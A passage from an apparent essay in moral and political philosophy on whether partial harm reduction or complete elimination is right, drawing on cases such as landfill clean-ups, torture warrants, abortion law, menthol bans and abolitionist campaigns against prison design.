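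Small risks can also be worth worrying about. In *Patient perspectives on patient similarity-based risk communication for uncontrolled type 2 diabetes*, several patients were troubled by a 1% risk of complications, and one pointed out that 1% of ten thousand people is a hundred. This concern is reasonable. The mistake would be to give up more to remove the last 1% than to remove a larger risk of the same harm.

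Reassuring people can also do harm, however. A presidential commission expected the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the public reaction for a 30-year halt in building new American nuclear plants, and think that pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more damage to health. When people worry because they misunderstand a risk, explaining it may be cheaper than eliminating it, but this works only if they trust whoever explains it.

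Distrust can itself be a reason to choose zero. Suppose that complete clean-ups always work but partial ones achieve only a share a of the reduction that officials promise. In the version where the complete clean-up prevents five cases on paper, it really prevents 4 + a, because the work in the larger city is still partial. Either alternative prevents 6a. The complete clean-up is better when

4 + a > 6a

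which means when a is less than 0.8. Someone who expects partial clean-ups to deliver less than 80% of what officials promise should therefore choose the complete one. The question excludes this reason by stating the results as facts, but respondents who had seen officials break such promises may not have believed them.

The question does give enough information to judge fairness, which counts against the complete clean-up. Both cities start with four cancer cases a year per million people. Partly cleaning both landfills leaves two per million in each city. The complete clean-up that prevents five cases leaves none in the smaller city and 3.5 per million in the larger one. Fairness to those still exposed favours zero when it means zero for everyone, but here people in the larger city would face a higher risk than under the partial clean-up so that the smaller city could have none.

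Russian roulette is in some ways a better test of bias. The player knows the odds, nobody has to monitor the gun afterwards, and no other city is left with the risk. Apart from a moment of fear, the main good reason to pay more to remove the only bullet is that the player's family might need the money. A better landfill survey would tell respondents that every option requires the same monitoring and causes the same worry, and count how many still chose the complete clean-up.

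## Moral reasons that do not depend on the amount of harm

In 1996, doctors at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle were treating Somali families who wanted their daughters circumcised. The doctors feared that if they refused, the families would have the girls cut far more severely elsewhere, so they considered offering a small nick under local anaesthetic that would remove no tissue. The hospital dropped the idea after protesters objected. The American Academy of Pediatrics suggested something similar in 2010 and withdrew it within weeks.

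Some opponents doubted that the nick would replace worse cutting, but others would have objected even if it had. They thought that no doctor should cut a healthy girl's genitals for the sake of custom, and that a hospital with a procedure for doing so would be treating it as acceptable. They weren't overvaluing the removal of the last part of a risk, as someone playing Russian roulette may do by paying too much to remove the only bullet.

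The strength of this objection depends on whether the measure withdraws permission or grants it. Suppose a government thinks a practice is wrong and can cut it from 1,000 cases a year to 400. If the practice is legal, the government can forbid the worst 600 cases. If it is already illegal but widespread, the government may have to license a milder version. The reduction is the same, but in the second case officials have approved 400 acts they believe to be wrong. The Seattle proposal would have granted permission in this way. A ban on the smallest cages for hens withdraws permission, though Francione would say that it also makes the remaining cages respectable.

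### Constraints and thresholds

Consequentialists rank policies by the value of their outcomes. They can treat the violation of a right as much worse than the pain it causes, but they still prefer 400 violations to 1,000, so they would support either measure. Robert Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held instead that rights are constraints on what anyone may do. On his view, a doctor may not violate one girl's rights even to stop other people from violating the rights of five. Philosophers call views with such constraints deontological.

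A moral constraint limits what a person may do themselves. It doesn't stop a legislator from forbidding 600 of 1,000 legal cases, because forbidding them violates nobody's rights. Someone who believes in rights therefore has good reason to refuse to perform or license a milder version of a wrong, but little reason to vote against a law that forbids only part of it.

Few people think every constraint holds no matter how much harm results from following it. Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, think a constraint stops applying when following it would lead to enough harm. Suppose killing one innocent person would save H others. A consequentialist who counts only lives approves of the killing if H is more than 1, and an absolutist never approves. A threshold deontologist approves if H is more than some much larger number T, perhaps 1,000.

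Larry Alexander attacked this position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). Nothing seems to explain why the threshold T should be 1,000 rather than 900. If T is 1,000 and exactly 1,000 people are in danger, the killing is still forbidden, but someone could make it permissible by pushing one more person into danger, who would then be rescued with the rest. Defenders can reply that a vague boundary is still a boundary, and that people endangered on purpose shouldn't count towards T. These are fair answers for a philosopher, but a government must set a number or let officials judge each case, and officials who want to act will tend to find that the threshold has been met.

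### The all or nothing problem

People who think that only elimination is right sometimes conclude that a half measure is worse than nothing. A puzzle from Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) helps to show what is wrong with this inference. In the version that Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, discusses, two children are about to die. A bystander can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing both arms, or save both children by making the same sacrifice. Two claims seem true:

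1. The bystander may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so large.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both costs nothing extra.

Horton adds the seemingly obvious principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. It seems to follow that a bystander who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither. But if the bystander dislikes one of the children and is willing to give up both arms to save the other, it would be absurd to advise letting both die.

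Horton gives up the first claim for some people. A bystander who is willing to lose both arms for one child can't use the loss as an excuse for leaving the other, and so ought to save both. If the bystander still won't do that, the next best thing is to save one. Pummer finds two difficulties with this. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond the call of duty, because anyone willing to make it was already obliged to. It also treats mean people more leniently, because if two bystanders both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to help has done wrong.

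Pummer instead rejects the principle that links the two claims to the conclusion. In another of his examples, someone can press one button to save a hundred children, or a second button to save the same hundred and also another child's foot. Whoever presses either button falls into a pit of red-hot coals. Nobody is required to press a button, and it would be wrong to press the first and let a child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be ridiculous to say that someone who won't press the second button ought to let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that a person who isn't going to do the best thing may do either the next best thing or nothing.

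In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz explains how a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. He distinguishes reasons, which count in favour of an act, from prerogatives, which only make it permissible not to do something better. In his illustration, he scores each option on both.

| | Do nothing | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

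One option rules out another if the reasons for the first exceed the combined reasons and prerogatives for the second. Saving both rules out saving one, since 10 is more than 5, but it doesn't rule out doing nothing, which has a total of 11. So saving one is wrong and doing nothing is permissible, even though there is more reason to save one than to do nothing. Douglas Portmore avoids the puzzle by denying that there is more moral reason to save one child than none. Jeff McMahan avoids it by suggesting that saving one may be wrong without being impermissible. Muñoz thinks both responses have significant drawbacks, and his own solution seems to give up less.

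If a parliament could ban all cages for hens as easily as half of them, banning half would be wrong, but it wouldn't follow that the parliament should ban none. Abolitionists who say "all or nothing" need a further reason, such as a prediction that a partial ban will delay a full one.

Ministers who ban a harmful product also differ from the bystander because they make no comparable personal sacrifice. Protecting people from serious harm is part of their job too, so they are rarely morally permitted to do nothing. Pummer thinks that someone who could save both children without personal sacrifice ought to save both and, failing that, ought to save one. A government that doesn't ban a harmful product therefore usually has a duty to take the next best measure, although ministers do have to weigh the burdens a ban places on citizens.

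Pummer also warns against treating an option that someone has decided not to take as if it didn't exist. Politicians who could pass a full ban but choose not to often talk as if they lacked the votes. If a full ban can't get enough votes, a partial one may be the best act available, and passing it isn't wrong. If the governing party has the votes but doesn't want to upset its donors, a partial ban is still better than nothing, but the party does wrong by not passing the full one.

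### Voting for an imperfect law

Catholic teaching prohibits abortion absolutely but permits support for partial measures against it. In *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), a letter to the whole Church, Pope John Paul II wrote that moral prohibitions hold "always and everywhere, without exception", and that no good consequence can redeem an act that breaks one. He also wrote that it is never permissible to cooperate formally in evil, which means taking a direct part in a wrong or sharing the wrongdoer's intention. Even so, he did not forbid every vote for a law that allows some abortions.

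Section 73 of the letter, in a passage quoted in Rodríguez Luño's *The Catholic Lawmaker and the Problem of a Seriously Unjust Law*, permits such a vote when legislators can't completely repeal a law that allows abortion. A legislator whose "absolute personal opposition" to abortion is well known may then support proposals that limit the law's harm. John Paul II called this a proper attempt to limit the law's evil aspects, not illicit cooperation with it. Catholic Answers' *Limiting the Harm of Abortion Laws* adds that in the case he described, the stricter law has a real chance of passing and reducing the number of abortions.

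The requirement that the legislator's opposition be well known has no obvious effect on how many abortions take place. It seems intended to prevent the public from taking the vote as approval. The reasoning doesn't depend on agreeing with the Church about abortion. A legislator who thinks factory farming gravely wrong could vote for larger cages on the same terms, as long as the public knew that the legislator wanted no cages at all.

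Catholic writers disagree about how much section 73 allows. Colin Harte argued that nobody may vote for a law that itself leaves some of the unborn unprotected, even if it is stricter than the existing law. John Finnis argued that such a vote can be just, because the legislator intends the added protection and only accepts that some of the unborn remain unprotected. Watt, who edited a debate between them, places her view somewhere between theirs.

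Suppose a bill lowers the time limit for abortion from 24 weeks to 12. Even if the bill states that abortion is lawful up to 12 weeks, it only adds a prohibition, because those abortions were already lawful. Finnis seems right about this case. But as Rodríguez Luño explains, section 73 also covers a more permissive law that is only coming up for a vote. If abortion is illegal now, a legislator might support a 12-week limit to prevent a 24-week limit from passing. That bill would grant a new permission, and the defence of it depends on a prediction that the 24-week bill would otherwise pass. If the prediction is wrong, the legislator has helped to legalise abortions that would have stayed illegal.

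### Rotten compromises and degrees of complicity

Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, suggests that people have mixed feelings about compromise because they hold two pictures of politics: one like trade, where anything can be exchanged, and one like religion, where bargaining over something holy betrays it. This may be why some arguments between supporters of reduction and supporters of elimination are never resolved. Someone who sees nuclear weapons in the second way finds it offensive, as well as mistaken, to ask what number of warheads is best.

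Margalit accepts most compromises and even thinks that peace can be justified without being just. But he holds that people must refuse a "rotten" compromise whatever the consequences. Commonweal quotes him defining these as compromises that "establish or maintain regimes of cruelty and humiliation". His main example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks it was rotten because the other party was Hitler, who denied that all people share a common humanity. He doesn't think the agreement's content made it rotten, since a democratic German government could have made a respectable argument for the same transfer.

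A compromise can also be rotten because of its terms. Margalit's example is the clauses on slavery in the United States Constitution. He says one such clause is enough to spoil the whole agreement, like "a cockroach in the soup" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise*).

The US Constitution protected slavery by barring Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and by requiring free states to return those who escaped. Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade left slavery in place but gave slaveholders no such guarantees. This difference is useful for judging other partial measures. A limit on a cruel practice is easier to defend if it does not guarantee that the rest can continue, for example by ruling out further cuts for twenty years.

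It is hard to accept that such compromises are wrong whatever the consequences. If the northern delegates had refused these clauses, the southern states might have formed their own country, and slavery might have lasted longer there. Commonweal also points out that Margalit finds compromise with Stalin more acceptable than compromise with Hitler, because Stalin's regime, though cruel, did not exclude anyone from humanity altogether. Once he ranks inhuman regimes by how evil they are, his absolute rule begins to look like a very high threshold.

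In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the political philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. On their account, people are complicit when they knowingly contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. How much blame a contributor deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they contributed, how much difference their contribution made and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They hold that complicity always counts against an act, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

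Lepora and Goodin discuss the refugee camps that formed outside Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. Many of the killers had also fled there, and they controlled the camps and diverted aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other aid workers stayed because refugees would otherwise have died. Lepora and Goodin also discuss a doctor who treats a prisoner between torture sessions. The treatment relieves suffering but may make the next session possible. They think the doctor can be complicit and still be right to help.

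This approach explains why two people who work on the same partial measure may be in different moral positions. An inspector who measures cages contributes very little to farms that would operate anyway, whereas an engineer whose invention makes an unjust prison system cheap enough to expand contributes a great deal to that system, even if each prisoner suffers less.

### Torture warrants

International law bans torture completely, but governments still practise it. After the attacks of September 2001, the American law professor Alan Dershowitz argued in *Why Terrorism Works* (2002) that officials would torture a suspect who knew where a bomb was about to explode, whatever the law said. He said he was against torture, but if it was going to happen, a judge should have to approve it in advance. He expected warrants to make officials accountable and reduce the amount of torture.

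This is a partial measure that grants permission. If there are n secret cases a year under the ban, and warrants would lead to w approved cases while u secret ones continued, Dershowitz needs

w + u < n

If there would be 50 cases of torture without warrants (n), and 10 authorized cases (w) and 15 secret ones (u) with them, warrants halve the amount of torture. But officers who used to fear prosecution may start to apply for warrants, and a judge who hears that thousands of people could die will find it hard to refuse. If authorized cases rise to 60, warrants increase the total even if all secret torture stops.

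The results of similar rules count against Dershowitz. In 1987 an Israeli commission accepted "a moderate measure of physical pressure" in interrogations, within secret guidelines. In 1998 the human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the security service was torturing about 85% of the Palestinians it interrogated, or at least 850 people a year. Israel's Supreme Court ruled against the methods in 1999. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department approved waterboarding on the understanding that interrogators wouldn't repeat it substantially, and the CIA then used it on one prisoner 183 times in a month. Neither country required a judge's warrant, so Dershowitz can say that nobody has tried his safeguard.

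Jeremy Waldron defended the complete ban on torture in *Torture and Positive Law* (2005). He called the ban a legal archetype, a rule that expresses the spirit of a whole body of law. It expresses the principle that law does not operate through brutality, which judges and officials rely on when they forbid police beatings, forced confessions and cruel punishments. Waldron thought all these rules would be harder to defend if judges could approve torture.

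He also objected to the demand for an exact definition of how much pain counts as torture. A taxpayer can reasonably ask exactly how much the law allows him to deduct, but a man has no legitimate interest in knowing exactly how hard he may push his wife, because he shouldn't be pushing her at all. An exact limit encourages people to go right up to it, which is harmless for tax deductions but not for torture.

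Much of Waldron's argument is a prediction that warrants would lead to more beatings and forced confessions. Those harms count as side effects of warrants, and they don't show that the ban has value apart from the cases it prevents. To isolate that value, suppose that warrants would cut torture from 50 cases a year to 25 without weakening any other rule. Defenders of the ban can still say that a torturer who breaks the law is a criminal whom the state may punish, whereas under warrants the state itself chooses to torture 25 people in its citizens' name. That difference is real, but 25 more people would be tortured under the ban, and an appeal to the character of the law is a poor answer to them. The absolutist's position is much easier to hold in practice, because nobody can promise that warrants would halve the number. Given the evidence from Israel and the CIA, someone who cares only about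 the number of victims also has good reason to support a complete ban.

### Disagreement and unenforceability

Weinstock (2020), in *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, gives two grounds on which a government should regulate a practice to make it less harmful instead of banning it. The first is that a ban cannot be enforced, or can be enforced only by spending too much money or restricting civil rights too much. Stopping all casual drug use, for example, would take so much surveillance that people would have no real privacy. The second is that reasonable people disagree about whether the practice is wrong, as they do about sex work, recreational drugs and assisted dying. A ban then denies equal status to people who reasonably think the law should allow the practice. Weinstock wants both sides to "change the subject" from who is right to how to limit the damage.

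Weinstock thinks that disagreement is a better reason to oppose a ban than the difficulty of enforcing it. Needle exchanges began with workers who did not judge the people they helped, but someone who opposes a ban only because it can't be enforced still condemns the users and would bring the ban back if enforcement became cheaper. Disagreement also limits what officials should consider regulating, whereas an official who thinks only about enforcement has to consider regulating anything the police can't stop. Weinstock mentions the Seattle proposal as an example. Following Margalit, he holds that some compromises are unacceptable even if they would reduce harm, because they give weight to values that no society of equals can accept.

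Weinstock's account is weakest in its reliance on the word "reasonable", whose boundaries he calls one of the most vexed questions in political philosophy. In 1787 many educated people defended slavery. Their view fails if being reasonable requires treating all people as equals, but that test doesn't determine who counts. Francione and meat eaters disagree about whether animals count, and the animals can't take part in the debate. Weinstock's account is most convincing for practices such as drug use, where the people at risk are mainly those who choose the practice, and least convincing where the risk falls mainly on others.

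### When a substitute creates a duty to stop

Whether a practice is wrong may also depend on the alternatives. Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, distinguishes intrinsic wrongs, such as torture for fun, from contingent wrongs, which are practices that become wrong only when something better is available. Surgery without anaesthetic was acceptable until doctors had ether and chloroform in the 1840s. Turner proposes that it is wrong to continue a harmful practice once a less harmful alternative is affordable, is accessible and does the same job.

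This principle requires eliminating a harmful technology by replacing it, whereas needle exchanges make drug injection safer without ending it. Turner says the principle doesn't automatically justify a legal ban, but he thinks it can justify one when people are slow to change. American cars had seat belts by the late 1960s, but only about 14% of drivers and passengers wore them in 1984, before state laws required them to. Good substitutes for lead house paint existed by the 1950s, but Americans kept using lead paint in homes until a federal ban in 1978.

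It can be hard to decide whether an alternative serves the same purpose as the original. A veggie burger may match the protein in beef but not the taste. Self-driving cars take away the pleasure of driving, but if they cut road deaths by even 10%, they would save about 135,000 lives a year. Turner proposes that the worse the harm, and the more of it the alternative avoids, the less closely the alternative has to match the original. He thinks factory farming is so cruel that people should give up its products even if the substitutes are imperfect.

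A little algebra shows where the sliding scale leads. Suppose that a practice brings benefits worth B, that the alternative keeps a share e of them, and that switching avoids harm worth A. Switching is worthwhile if the lost benefit, (1 − e)B, is less than A, which means

e > 1 − A/B

If B is 100 and A is 10, the alternative has to keep more than 90% of the benefit. If A is 80, it has to keep more than 20%, and if A is more than 100, people should stop even without a substitute. This is the kind of sliding scale Turner describes, and it is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. He says every moral theory should accept his principle, but a deontologist has no reason to want this version for an intrinsic wrong such as torture, because the torturer's lost fun shouldn't count at all.

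Turner's principle may also demand too much. If virtual reality could imitate travel perfectly, the principle would seem to forbid ordinary holidays. Turner replies that being in the real place may be part of the point of travel, and that the principle should apply only when both the harm and the improvement are large. The second reply is safer, because people who like a harmful practice can nearly always claim that doing the real thing is part of the point.

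### The abolitionist reply

Abolitionists say that a less harmful version of an unjust technology keeps the injustice going. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes how the American Institute of Architects decided in 2020 to ban its members from designing execution chambers and spaces for prolonged solitary confinement. Raphael Sperry, who led the campaign for the ban, argued that the quality of a prison's design matters less than whether the people inside should be there. One objection is that the prisons will be built anyway, designed by architects who care less about prisoners.

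A team that included Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at MIT, faced the same problem with software. It had hoped to improve the algorithms that advise American judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded Barabas that better predictions about defendants would help sustain an unjust system. The team instead built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

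The abolitionists that Prospect describes object to measures that improve the system, but they accept some partial measures. One of them, the lawyer Sharlyn Grace, wants to shrink the system as far as possible until there is enough power to end it. Facial recognition shows the difference between improving a system and shrinking it. In Michigan, police held Robert Williams, a Black man, for 30 hours after a computer wrongly matched him to blurred video of a thief. Developers could make the software equally accurate for everyone, which would prevent such mistakes. But police might then use it much more, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, and people who objected to constant surveillance would be worse off. More than 20 American cities and states have instead banned or restricted police use, though some later reversed those decisions.

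This reply combines a forecast that the improved version will spread or last longer with a claim about complicity. The forecast could be wrong in any particular case. The claim about complicity holds even if the forecast is wrong, but Lepora and Goodin are right that it can be outweighed. A designer who refuses to work on solitary cells avoids complicity, but the prisoner suffers any harm that results from the refusal. What prisoners themselves want therefore matters a lot, and their views may differ from those of the people who speak for them.

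Some of the people closest to a harm would rather eliminate it than reduce it. In *Harm Reduction is a Social Movement*, Solanki (2019) writes that some health workers and some Black and Indigenous communities in North America are sceptical about reducing drug-related harm and prefer to eliminate it. Active drug users have made a different complaint. Solanki quotes the activist Paul Cherashore, who wrote in 2001 that policies designed by professionals who don't use drugs will meet the needs of professionals.

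### Who bears what is left

Two partial measures can leave the same total harm but distribute it very differently. Suppose one measure leaves 100 deaths a year, all in a town of 10,000 people, and another leaves 150 spread over a region of a million. The first saves 50 more lives a year, but each person in the town faces a yearly risk of 1%, compared with 0.015% for each person in the region under the second. Contractualists who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon ask whether each person could reasonably reject a policy, and the people in the town have a much stronger complaint than anyone in the region. It is doubtful that their complaint is strong enough to justify 50 more deaths, but it is a good reason not to look only at the total.

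In 2009 Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as fruit and cloves but left menthol on sale. R Street Institute's *Harm Reduction Means a Freer, Healthier Society* notes that Black Americans smoke less than white Americans but are more likely to use menthol products. Pummer describes a similar case, a version of the rescue puzzle in which someone sacrifices both arms to save one child's arm, when the same sacrifice would also have saved another child's life. He thinks leaving out the second child may be so disrespectful that doing nothing would have been better. The menthol exemption was not quite as gratuitous, because a wider ban would have met more resistance from tobacco companies. But people could fairly ask why Congress protected other children and not those most likely to smoke menthol.

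Even so, people left unprotected by an exemption may not all want a ban. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning menthol cigarettes in 2022, some civil rights groups supported it, while the American Civil Liberties Union warned that a ban would give the police another reason to stop Black people. The government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Bans can also make life worse for people who continue the practice. Weinstock mentions evidence that laws against buying sex have reduced prostitution in some countries but worsened conditions for those who still sell sex.

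Eliminating a technology can also place a heavy burden on a small group. Most people can do without plastic straws, but some disabled people can't drink safely without one that bends. When England banned the sale of plastic straws in 2020, it let pharmacies keep selling them and restaurants supply them on request. Without these exemptions, the loss would have been tiny in a national total but very large for the people affected, which is a reason to exempt them however few they are.

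The liberty objection to total bans doesn't depend on how many people a ban affects either. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may restrict competent adults only to prevent harm to others. If he is right, a single remaining willing smoker has as strong a claim to be left alone as each of a million smokers would. Taxes and rules about where people may smoke still leave them the choice to smoke, which a complete ban removes. The R Street Institute defends harm reduction partly as a way to improve health without taking away individual freedom.

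Addiction weakens the objection, since about two thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, and a ban might help them do so. The objection has no force where the victims are other people, because nobody has a right to run a sweatshop or keep a slave, however much they value doing so. But enforcement can violate the liberty of people who never used the product. The last hidden supplies are hard to find, so the police may have to search many homes, and almost everyone living in them will be innocent.
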